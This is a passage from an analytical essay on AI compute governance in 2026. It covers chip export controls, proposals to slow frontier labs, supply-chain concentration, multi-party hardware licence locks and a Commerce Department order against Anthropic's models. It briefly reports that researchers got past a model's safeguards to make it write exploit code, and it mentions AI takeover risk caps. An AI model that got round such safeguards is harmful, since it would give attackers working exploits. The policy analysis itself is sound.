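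Rhodium Group thinks a muddled policy between the two is more likely than either one, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and the influence of its technology advisers rises and falls. A large gap in compute also doesn't guarantee a large gap in AI. In August, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compared China with the G7 countries and their partners, and found the G7 side dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure but the two sides level in AI models.

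### The case for a democratic lead

Anthropic's May 2026 paper is one of the fullest arguments for controls on rivals. The company argues that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could give democracies a lead of 12 to 24 months. In its preferred scenario for 2028, China would not match that year's major American models until 2029 or 2030.

Anthropic gives several reasons for wanting such a lead. AI could free authoritarian governments from needing people for surveillance and repression. If a Chinese lab had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese state could have used it to break into American infrastructure. A close race would also press labs on both sides to release models before testing them properly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests that a country three years behind in powerful AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War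 marines.

These are reasons to prefer one leader to another, but they don't show that a long American lead would leave power less concentrated. In Anthropic's preferred scenario, a few labs, all American, lead the world by a growing margin. In the scenario it fears, Chinese models are only a few months behind, which is the less concentrated outcome. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls, because they would hold back its Chinese competitors and it would probably be one of the leading labs.

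Defenders of the controls can reply that a close race might not stay close. If AI greatly speeds up research, whichever side gets slightly ahead could pull away, and the winner might be the Chinese Communist Party. This is a serious argument for preventing China from taking the lead, but an American lead of several months might be enough for that, and the argument doesn't justify continuing to widen it. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't stop developing AI while China continues. He asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, and why anyone should treat models as decisive when manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances matter too.

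### Do controls speed up self-reliance?

Critics reply that controls on China defeat their own purpose. The think tank ITIF (2025) supported keeping advanced chips from China's military but opposed the restrictions on Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with earlier controls. Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss from the H20 restrictions. ITIF argued that American chip companies need foreign revenue to pay for their next products, and that the controls had given China a reason to build its own. An article in The Cipher Brief says the controls gained time but also encouraged a Chinese industry independent of the West.

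Anthropic answers that Beijing began its main programmes for chip self-sufficiency years before the export controls. Despite large subsidies, Chinese companies still can't buy EUV lithography machines or make high-bandwidth memory at scale. Anthropic cites a forecast, based on company roadmaps, that Huawei will produce only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The Hudson Institute finds that Nvidia's best chip is five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and thinks the ratio could reach 17 by 2027.

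Beijing's chip programmes predate the controls, so China wanted its own chips anyway, but the controls may still have helped its chipmakers. A state can subsidise a chipmaker for years without persuading Alibaba to buy an inferior chip, while a ban on the better one may persuade it at once. This would give Huawei customers, revenue and engineers who learn to write software for its hardware.

But selling more chips might not keep China dependent either. Rhodium Group says Beijing is trying to do without American chips to become self-reliant, and expects it to continue under a muddled American policy. If so, American sales would give Chinese labs more compute now without delaying China's self-reliance. The controls have probably strengthened Chinese chipmaking somewhat but left China with less compute than it would otherwise have had. Because chipmaking machines and memory are so hard to make,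 I don't expect the gain in chipmaking to outweigh the lost compute soon.

 

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay from mid-2025, raises a danger that a compute ratio can't measure. If Beijing believed that American companies were using Taiwanese chips to get close to human-level AI, it might take action against Taiwan that it would not otherwise consider. China has already retaliated with restrictions on critical minerals.

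### Slowing the leader

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing the automation of AI development. According to experts cited by Fortune (2026), the labs wanted the government involved because a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, sets out four ways the US government could control the pace of frontier AI development. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies would have to use all their compute to serve outside customers. They could keep earning money but couldn't train new frontier models.

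A milder rule would reserve at least 70% of each company's compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors can't easily tell safety research from other research, so companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that used the safety share to improve its models would then give those improvements to its competitors.

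A quota of this kind slows the leader without reducing its advantage over other companies under the same rule. If two American labs have 100 and 25 units of compute and can use 5% of it to improve their models, they have 5 and 1.25 units for that work, and the ratio is still 4:1. A lab outside the rule gains on both. With only 10 units, it could match the larger lab's 5 by using half of its compute for research. A cap set at the same number of units for every company would also narrow the gap between the two American labs.

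The third proposal would bar companies from using an AI model in their AI research until, say, nine months after it finished training. The public could then have a new model before the lab's own researchers could use it to build the next one. In Sytsma's model of economic growth, most lasting leads came from AI that sped up the leader's research, and this rule addresses that cause directly. But the AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at only four to eight months. Chinese labs not bound by the rule might therefore do research with better models than American labs were allowed to use.

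The fourth proposal limits risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work would lead to an irreversible AI takeover, and the government might require that chance to stay below 1% a month. A company with safer methods could move faster. The AI Futures Project thinks this would be the best system if the government ran it well, but warns that officials could punish a company they disliked more easily with a subjective risk estimate than with a compute quota.

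*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) made a related proposal in September. Independent evaluators would work inside each frontier company, democratic governments and companies would agree on limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, though Amodei still opposes a pause.

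In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Amodei wants to set the speed of a race that his own company, Anthropic, is winning. Whether a limit would protect Anthropic's position depends on what it limits. A cap on how fast every lab may improve would keep the labs in their current order, while a cap on the level of capability any lab may reach would make the leader wait there as the others catch up.

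### Does slowing down require holding rivals back?

According to Rhodium Group, supporters of strict controls argue that the United States can risk slowing its own development only if it also slows China's. Amodei combines the two policies, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei supports three bills to tighten chip controls. On this view, controls on rivals might reduce the concentration of power by making controls on the leader possible.

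The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped, so the first year of a slowdown may not need tighter controls. The catch-up time is longer than America's present lead because Chinese labs would slow down too, since they train on the outputs of American models and use algorithms that Americans discovered. American labs are also vulnerable to theft by foreign governments. If they used a slowdown to improve their security, they might later have a larger lead than if they had raced ahead and lost their best models to spies.

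A longer slowdown by the United States alone would require a larger lead, and controls on rivals could provide it. Suppose they lengthen the American lead from 8 months to 20. If American labs then spend 12 months on safety work instead of improving their models, the lead returns to 8 months. If they continue at full speed, it stays at 20. The same controls on rivals therefore increase the lead unless something also limits the American labs.

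At the start of December 2026, the United States has the November rule but no law that limits how fast its own labs may advance. Amodei wants to slow down without giving up the American lead, so even his full plan would keep the United States ahead of China. The plan's more promising effect is within the United States, where a speed limit on recursive self-improvement could stop one lab from getting far ahead of the others. Controls on rivals would deserve some credit for this if Congress would not pass the speed limit without them, but none if the speed limit never followed.

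An agreement that also bound China would weaken the case for controls on rivals. The AI Futures Project thinks such an agreement could gain years, or possibly decades, while American action alone would gain about a year. Anthropic expects a large American lead to make Beijing more willing to cooperate on safety, while The Cairo Review argues that the controls have prevented cooperation. Events so far don't strongly support either view. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The White House took these steps while export controls were in force, so the controls don't rule out all cooperation, but a hotline commits each country to far less than a limit on its most advanced AI would.

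### Raising those behind

Subsidised access avoids some of these difficulties because it doesn't require anyone to stop the leader or deny compute to a rival. Konwinski's proposed research commons would work this way. The AI Futures Project's quota also includes a version of it, since companies could meet the 25% safety requirement by donating compute to outside safety organisations.

A public computing cluster would have to be very large to affect who leads. At the end of 2025, a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips would have been enormous by academic standards, but only about 6% as large as OpenAI's compute supply. Researchers could still use it to examine the leading models and find their faults, which would be a check on the leader even if they couldn't build a competing model with it.

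Giving a country access to compute can also give the supplier power over it. Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met its standards, which include safeguards against AI-powered repression. Smaller members would have more compute than they could obtain alone, but they would depend on the countries that make the chips. He describes the members as fully sovereign, but a member that might lose its chips by leaving would have less freedom than this suggests.

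Rhodium's transactional scenario involves the same trade-off. Chinese companies would have more compute than under strict enforcement, so they would be better able to build advanced AI. But they would rent part of it from American cloud providers, which could cut them off. The United States would give up some of its lead in the ability to build advanced AI and gain more control over Chinese companies' access to compute. Chips that a buyer owns spread power more durably than chips it rents, which is also why a government worried about a rival would rather have the rival rent them.

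Amodei proposes that anyone facing regulatory or legal action by their government should have a right to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. This would do little about a race between labs, but it would do more about the exclusive access to capable AI that Davidson and his co-authors warn of.

### How better algorithms wear down the limits

All limits on compute weaken as developers learn to do more with less of it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of this improvement. Through the access effect, more people can afford to reach a given level of capability. Through the performance effect, those with the most compute can use the same improvements to reach new levels first, so they may keep their lead even as older capabilities spread.

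The access effect weakens fixed thresholds most. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years. A rule that covers only runs above 10^26 will by then miss models far more capable than those it was meant to cover. Such a rule would already miss most of Anthropic's 2026 models, according to the December essay by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer.

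DeepSeek showed that export controls have the same problem. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how DeepSeek's R1 model, which was comparable to OpenAI's o1 but used a fraction of the compute, encouraged people who thought chip controls rested on a false assumption. Anthropic replies that researchers need compute to discover better algorithms, so a country with more chips will tend to find more of them.

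A compute gap can be roughly converted into a time lag by assuming that China's effective compute, which counts both chips and better algorithms, grows sixfold a year and that both countries devote the same share of their compute to their best models. China would then need 12 months to reach the present American level if the gap were sixfold and about 17 months if it were twelvefold, so doubling the gap adds only about five months. Rhodium's range for 2030 of 3 to 17 times would mean lags of about 7 to 19 months. Current Chinese models are closer to the frontier than a sixfold gap would imply on these assumptions, probably in part because their developers also learn from American models.

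Limits on the leader weaken over time in a similar way. Suppose a company that had spent half its compute on improving its models could now spend only 5%, a tenfold cut. If each year its total compute quadrupled and its algorithms became three times as efficient, it would regain its old level of effective research compute in about 11 months. With no progress in algorithms, this would take about 20 months. The true figure probably lies between the two, since the cut would slow the search for better algorithms.

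The AI Futures Project would have the government measure the capabilities of each company's models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the quotas as the models improve. This should remain effective longer than a limit set at a fixed number of operations, but officials would have to monitor the work inside every leading lab and repeatedly decide how fast each could advance.

A limit on compute can also create risks when it ends. If an international agreement left large numbers of chips idle and then collapsed, their owners could start using them all at once. The country or company with the most idle chips would gain the most from the collapse, so it might have a reason to bring it about.

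## How many independent gatekeepers there are

Every limit on compute, whether it restrains rivals or the leader, gives power to whoever sets it. Defenders of gatekeeping reply that no single actor holds this power, because several firms and states control different steps of the supply chain and would stop one another from abusing it. This is premise 3. Counting these firms and states is easier than predicting whether they would stop one another.

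### How concentrated each step is

Akimitsu measures the steps with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities use to judge mergers. The index is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares. A market with one supplier scores 100², or 10,000, and a market with four equal suppliers scores 4 × 25², or 2,500. US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce that score.

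| Step | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (largest provider) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest maker) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |

Akimitsu squares only the shares of suppliers that his sources name. Small suppliers that a source groups together count toward the market total but add nothing to the score, so each score is a lower bound. In packaging, for example, TSMC's 90% share gives a score of 90², or 8,100. If a single rival held the other 10%, the score would rise only to 8,200.

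The quality of the data matters more than this convention. The cloud score comes from revenue, which Akimitsu treats as a stand-in for installed computing capacity. The model score comes from one day of traffic in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. This excludes people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, so the market for models may well be more concentrated than 1,150 suggests.

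Measured concentration also depends on whether one counts firms or countries. Akimitsu puts the index for organisations that release frontier models at around 500. When he groups the same organisations by nationality, the index is much higher, and it rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, although the 2026 figure covers only 23 models released by July. A score of 5,539 indicates more concentration than an even split between two countries would.

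A large market share gives a firm power over its customers only if they lack good alternatives. Akimitsu repeats a warning from the economist Carl Shapiro that a firm may have a large share because it is more efficient, in which case its customers might leave if it treated them badly. Akimitsu replies that he has defined his markets narrowly, around steps for which buyers have few or no substitutes. This is convincing for lithography and packaging, but less so for cloud computing, where a customer can often move to a competitor.

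He also distinguishes the power to raise a price from the power to withhold a product. A 1% rise in an input's price raises the finished product's cost by 1% multiplied by the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling its price would raise that cost by only 0.1%, but a chipmaker with no gallium could not make the chip. A supplier of a cheap, irreplaceable input therefore has little power over the finished product's cost but a great deal of power to disrupt its production by refusing to sell.

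Competition law offers little protection against these suppliers. An American merger review can affect cloud and AI companies, but it can't create a competitor to ASML or open a gallium refinery in another country. The HHI also doesn't show who has power over a supplier. ASML has a monopoly, yet it needs Dutch licences to export some of its machines and American technology to build them. TSMC dominates both fabrication and packaging, so a count of chokepoints will include it twice.

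### Who owns the chips

Ownership of finished chips looks much less concentrated than their manufacture. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about a quarter, equivalent to around 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. TPUs, which Google designs itself, made up almost 4 million of that total, so Nvidia has less power over Google than over the other large owners.

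Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting chips they rent abroad or chips that smugglers brought in. In April 2026, Epoch AI doubted that smugglers had brought in the millions of chips China would need to close much of the gap. Nanos, Patel and Sherman estimate that there are more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China, which suggests a larger smuggling trade, probably equivalent to a million or more H100s. That could roughly double the Chinese share, but Chinese companies would still own far less than the five American ones.

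Owning chips is also different from using them. Epoch AI credits compute to the cloud company that owns it, even if a lab has rented it. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its from Amazon and Google. These labs can build models only as long as the owners let them use the chips. Google can both build models and refuse compute to other labs, and some other gatekeepers also own or fund labs.

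By Akimitsu's method, the five largest owners don't make a highly concentrated market. Google's 25% share contributes 25², or 625. If the other four split their combined 46% equally, they would add about 530, for a total near 1,150. The total would stay below 1,700 under any other split that left Google the largest. But all five companies are based in the United States. If the American government could direct them all, they would count as one owner with a score of 71², or about 5,000.

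### When many vetoes count as few

Suppose somebody wants to use a large amount of compute to train AI systems to help overthrow a government, and needs five gatekeepers to cooperate. Each gatekeeper would refuse with probability 0.3. If they decide independently, all five cooperate with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so at least one refuses about 83% of the time.

Now suppose the five firms answer to two governments, and each firm does what its government decides. Only two decisions remain, so the chance of a refusal falls to 1 − 0.7², or 51%. If all five answer to one government, the chance is 30%.

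More gatekeepers with vetoes also block more harmless projects. If five gatekeepers each independently refuse 5% of harmless projects, together they will block 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

| Independent decisions | Abuses stopped | Legitimate projects blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 83% | 23% |
| Two | 51% | 10% |
| One | 30% | 5% |

The probabilities are invented, but they show how much the chance of a refusal depends on the gatekeepers being independent. That chance is lower when a government is itself the abuser. If there are two governments, only the other one might refuse, so the chance is 30%, and if there is only one, nobody refuses.

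Real companies are neither fully independent of their governments nor fully obedient to them, because they can sue, delay or complain in public. If the five firms followed a single government half the time and decided for themselves the other half, they would stop about 57% of abuses by an outsider and 42% of abuses by that government. A company's independence therefore matters most when its own government is the abuser, which is also when that government has the most reason to suppress it.

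The 83% also depends on a single refusal being enough. This is true of a gatekeeper that nobody can go around, such as ASML or TSMC. But cloud companies are substitutes for one another, so a customer whom Amazon turns away can try Microsoft. If three cloud companies would each independently refuse with probability 0.3, all three would refuse only 2.7% of the time.

Suppose an abuser needs ASML, TSMC, any one of three memory makers and any one of three cloud companies. Eight firms could refuse, but the abuser would fail only about 54% of the time, barely more than the 51% with two unavoidable gatekeepers. The figure may be somewhat higher at present because the memory makers have sold out, so a buyer refused by one might wait a long time for another. In general, competition between suppliers reduces each one's power to abuse its position and to stop abuse by others.

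A veto can stop a dangerous project, but it can't help a harmless company that another gatekeeper has wrongly cut off. If the United States refused to let Nvidia supply a European lab, the Dutch government could not make up for it by approving more exports from ASML. Someone would still have to design replacements for Nvidia's chips, and that might also require American software. Adding a gatekeeper therefore makes wrongful refusals more likely without giving the companies refused any remedy.

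### What allies did when Washington asked

The Netherlands offers the best evidence of how independent an allied gatekeeper is, because ASML has no competitor in EUV and the United States has made repeated demands. The Star's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024) reported that the Dutch government, under American pressure, has never let ASML ship its most advanced EUV machines to Chinese customers. In 2023 the government also restricted exports of some older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which can still print fairly advanced chips. The Biden administration then urged the Dutch to stop companies from servicing machines that Chinese customers had bought before those restrictions took effect, according to Fortune (2024).

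In September 2024 the Dutch government took back export licensing for two of ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, the 1970i and the 1980i, from the United States. The trade minister, Reinette Klever, said she was acting for the country's safety. The Dutch could now decide for themselves whether to require a licence, and they kept the requirement, as the Americans wanted.

The dispute became sharper in April 2026, when members of Congress introduced a bill on the issue. The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would give allies that make chipmaking equipment 150 days to adopt controls equivalent to America's. The deadline could be extended once, by up to 90 days. If an ally still hadn't complied, the US government would have to control that ally's exports itself, either by claiming jurisdiction over the machines or by restricting essential American parts inside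 them. The controls would cover every DUV immersion machine, whatever its performance, and the servicing of machines already installed in advanced Chinese fabs.

The United States could lift its own controls once an ally had adopted matching ones, but would have to reimpose them if the ally later materially weakened its controls. Allies could therefore still set stricter controls than the United States, but no longer more lenient ones. The law would expire after five years.

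ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains why Washington thinks it can do this. The machines of ASML and of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker, all rely on some American technology, so the United States could claim the right to restrict them under its foreign direct product rule. If the companies disobeyed, it could cut them off from that technology, fine them or even seize their assets.

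The Dutch government has openly opposed the bill. In June, the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, met the US commerce secretary and members of Congress, and said it was exceptional for him to take such concerns to Congress, according to The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs* (2026). Sjoerdsma (2026) told the Dutch parliament that each country is responsible for its own legislation. Dutch policy treats all countries alike and judges each application on its merits, whereas under the bill, officials would start from a presumption of refusal. But Sjoerdsma also said that the Netherlands broadly shares its partners' security concerns about advanced chip technology.

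By November, his ministry was calling extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". In the same debate, he said the cabinet was preparing for the bill to pass (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

The European Commission and several large EU states backed the Dutch against the MATCH Act, and Brussels considered retaliation, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026). The Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological advantage it was meant to protect, according to the same outlet's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

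This may have had some effect. *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) reports that in December Senator Ruben Gallego called the bill too broad and said Congress might not deal with it until 2027. He still expected enough support to continue restricting exports of advanced chip technology to China. A delay would show that an ally can slow Washington down and perhaps narrow its demands, but it would be little evidence of whether the ally could reverse them.

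Countries that follow Washington also risk Chinese retaliation. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a maker of less advanced chips, in 2025, partly because of American pressure. China retaliated, and the resulting shortages shut down Honda plants in Mexico, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. Sjoerdsma has also described a decree that allows Beijing to list and penalise foreign organisations that help carry out another country's extraterritorial laws. A company like ASML could face American penalties for selling to China and Chinese penalties for refusing.

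Japan has also mostly adjusted to American controls. ChinaTalk says the United States adopted stricter controls first and gave Japan and the Netherlands time to match them. CSIS notes that both countries would need considerable legislative work before they could join a new DUV regime. A slow legislature can therefore modestly check Washington, even when its government is willing to cooperate. The MATCH Act would weaken this check by setting a deadline.

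The United States has been able to work through companies in South Korea and Taiwan. TSMC stopped making Huawei's advanced chips after the United States extended its rules to foreign fabs in 2020. Since December 2024, American controls on high-bandwidth memory have also covered memory that Samsung and SK Hynix make in South Korea. The MATCH Act would exempt existing fabs in China owned by non-Chinese companies, including Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, so the South Korean and Taiwanese governments have less reason than the Dutch government to fight the bill.

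### Could an ally refuse the United States?

All of these disputes were about sales to China. An ally that objects to the United States' treatment of China can argue, delay or sell China a little more. To check the United States itself, an ally would have to withhold something that American labs need.

Taiwan could do the most damage by refusing, since 92% of leading-edge logic fabrication takes place there, by Akimitsu's figures. But it relies on the United States for weapons and for support against China, so refusing would risk its own security. South Korea could withhold most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Akimitsu's score for that market implies that SK Hynix and Samsung together have nearly four-fifths of it. Micron, the American maker, has a little over a fifth and could not quickly fill the gap.

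The Netherlands would have trouble denying chips to American AI labs alone. ASML sells machines to fabs, not to AI labs, and the fabs that make chips for American labs are mostly in Taiwan. To deprive OpenAI of chips, the Netherlands would have to block ASML's sales to TSMC, which would also deprive European companies of chips. The United States accounted for only about 16% of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to CSIS, compared with 27% for China. Losing American customers would hurt ASML less than losing American technology, without which it might be unable to build its machines.

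The record may still understate what allies would do in an emergency. They went along with controls on China partly because they shared the American concern. They might react differently to a coup in Washington, or to an American lab that openly sought dominance, and several might refuse together. The European response to the MATCH Act shows that they can organise when they feel threatened. But it took months of lobbying to produce a letter and talk of retaliation, even though most of them already agreed on the issue.

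### Fast and slow refusals

Some gatekeepers can act at once, while others can only affect what happens years later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of controlling AI hardware by how close they are to practical use, and counts suspending a customer's cloud account among those that already work. A provider can stop a customer's training run immediately. The customer may then look for another provider, perhaps in a country with weaker rules. Suspending accounts also doesn't stop companies that train models on their own chips, as Google and Meta do.

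A refusal to supply new chips would take longer to have an effect. If TSMC started no new logic dies for an American designer but finished those already in production, deliveries would continue for roughly four months. The chips its customers already owned would keep running after that.

If a lab has 15% of the world's AI compute when its supply stops, and the world's total triples in a year, as Epoch AI expected for 2026, the lab's share will fall to about 9% after six months and 5% after twelve. But the lab can still do everything it could do on the first day, and more if its algorithms improve. A chip embargo might prevent a lab from building transformative AI if it began a year before the lab was ready to do so, but it would probably achieve nothing if it began a month before.

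Cutting off lithography machines would take even longer to have an effect, because fabs can keep printing chips with the machines they have. ASML could shorten the delay by refusing to service those machines. The MATCH Act's definition of servicing includes repair, calibration, software updates and remote troubleshooting, which suggests that the machines need a lot of continuing help. This is presumably why the United States wanted the Dutch to stop servicing machines that China had already bought.

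So the gatekeepers that nobody can bypass tend to act slowly, and those that can act quickly have competitors. Nationality adds to this problem for premise 3. Nearly all the large cloud companies that serve American labs are American, while the most important foreign gatekeepers make machines, chips or memory. If an American lab, or the American government, were within months of lasting dominance, foreign gatekeepers could do little in time, and the companies that could act quickly would be subject to the US government's orders. Foreign vetoes are more useful years earlier, when refusing would require a large sacrifice and the danger would still be uncertain.

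With a remote off-switch, a supplier's refusal would take effect quickly. Ansari describes a proposal in which each chip needs a licence that expires, and the chip drops to 1% of its normal performance unless someone renews the licence. The supplier would then keep power over chips after selling them. He thinks the main objection is political, since many states would not accept one authority being able to disable their computers. If the United States held the switch, it would have a fast veto over its allies, while their vetoes over it would still be slow.

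### Keys held by several parties

Several proposals try to create independent vetoes by building them into the chips, using digitally signed licences. The issuer signs each licence with a private key that it keeps secret, and each chip stores the matching public key in memory that nobody can alter. The chip uses the public key to check the signature, so a forged licence won't work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes two other necessary parts, a meter that measures how much the chip has been used and a means of slowing the chip down when the licence runs out.

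In the simplest version, a single regulator issues the licences. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimates that existing chips could support such a scheme within a year if they had certain common security features. Someone with physical access to the chips might defeat it, but repeating the attack on thousands of chips could be difficult. This design adds no check on the regulator, who could switch off any chip in the scheme.

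A multi-party version requires more than one signature. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that the states where companies make the most advanced chips could make this feature compulsory. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting a separate "guarantee processor" beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could require a valid licence only for computations above a set size. According to Ansari, one version would require approval from all or a majority of a chosen group of governments.

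Requiring every signature stops more abuses than requiring a majority, but it also blocks more legitimate projects. In the earlier example, five independent decision-makers each refuse an abuse 30% of the time and wrongly refuse a legitimate project 5% of the time. If all five must sign, they stop 83% of abuses and block 23% of legitimate projects. If three signatures are enough, they block only about 0.1% of legitimate projects but stop just 16% of abuses, less than the 30% that one decision-maker would stop alone. This is because each decision-maker is more likely to approve an abuse than to refuse it, and a majority vote magnifies that tendency.

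Requiring four signatures out of five is a better compromise in this example. This rule stops a project only if at least two keyholders refuse, which happens for 47% of abuses and about 2% of legitimate projects. Two governments that both had to sign would stop slightly more abuses, 51%, but block 10% of legitimate projects. Extra keyholders can therefore reduce the number of legitimate projects blocked if the rule tolerates one refusal. They must still be independent, because if three of the five follow one government, that government can block any project on its own.

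The hardest question is who would hold the keys. Sastry and colleagues gave the example of a developer, a regulator and an auditor. If all three were American, they could restrain a reckless company, but they might not restrain a government that could put pressure on all of them. Dividing the keys among Washington, Brussels, Tokyo and Seoul would offer more protection against the US government. It would also give allies a quick way to block a single American training run, which they now lack. The United States has legal authority over Nvidia and most other designers of these chips, so it would have to agree to let foreign governments stop computations in its own data centres. It would probably want similar power over theirs.

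The Chinese government might also want a key. A Chinese keyholder would be the most independent of the American government and the most likely to refuse approval for reasons of its own. Leaving China out would make approvals easier, but China would then see the scheme as another control on rivals and have a strong reason to build chips without the lock.

Nobody has built a prototype of multi-party control, and Ansari rates it as speculative, his lowest category. The designers would have to decide what happens when a keyholder doesn't answer. If silence counts as refusal, a government can block a project without giving a reason, and a cyberattack on one keyholder can stop everyone's work. If silence counts as approval, an abuser can get approval just by keeping the keyholder offline until the deadline passes. The designers would also have to protect the keys from theft and agree on how to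 replace a keyholder, for example after a coup.

A lock on training runs would not restrict the use of finished models. Someone who got approval for an apparently harmless run could use the resulting model for a coup, unless the chips also needed permission to run models. Requiring that permission would extend the keyholders' power to everyday commercial use of AI.

Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop controls built into the chips, and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If serious work began at the end of 2026, the controls would become widespread between about 2032 and 2034, and until then most AI chips would run without needing anyone's signature.

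## How gatekeepers are captured, bypassed or become builders

Until chips carry such locks, officials and companies decide who gets compute under ordinary export law and commercial contracts, and some may misuse that power. A control is captured when it serves the private interests of the firm or official who operates it, or of those it is meant to restrain. Buyers may also bypass a control, or a gatekeeper may build advanced AI itself and use its control of compute against competitors. Events in the United States in 2026 are relevant to each of these dangers. Defenders of gatekeeping can accept that the dangers are real, but they have to show that power would have become at least as concentrated without compute controls.

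### The order to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either model, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

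The order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS, the export control bureau, can use to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports, effective immediately. BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

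Neither fits the order well. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person. Commerce also had to treat the use of a model over the internet as an export, which contradicted the bureau's earlier advice on cloud services. At the time, Congress was still considering a bill to give the bureau authority over remote access.

The government could argue that letting foreigners use a model amounts to handing it over, because they can train a copy on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts this. Engineers can also partly reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs, yet the regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The essay calls the order's legal backing novel and uncertain.

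The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the White House's former AI chief, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

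Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor and that every model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. If so, attackers could get elsewhere whatever the order denied them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the letter gave no details that would let outsiders check the government's case. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process that Congress had set out in law.

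Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but an "is informed" letter doesn't need their approval, S&P Global (2026) reported. A single department could therefore take away a product that Anthropic had released to hundreds of millions of people. Vetoes held by allied countries don't protect against this kind of decision.

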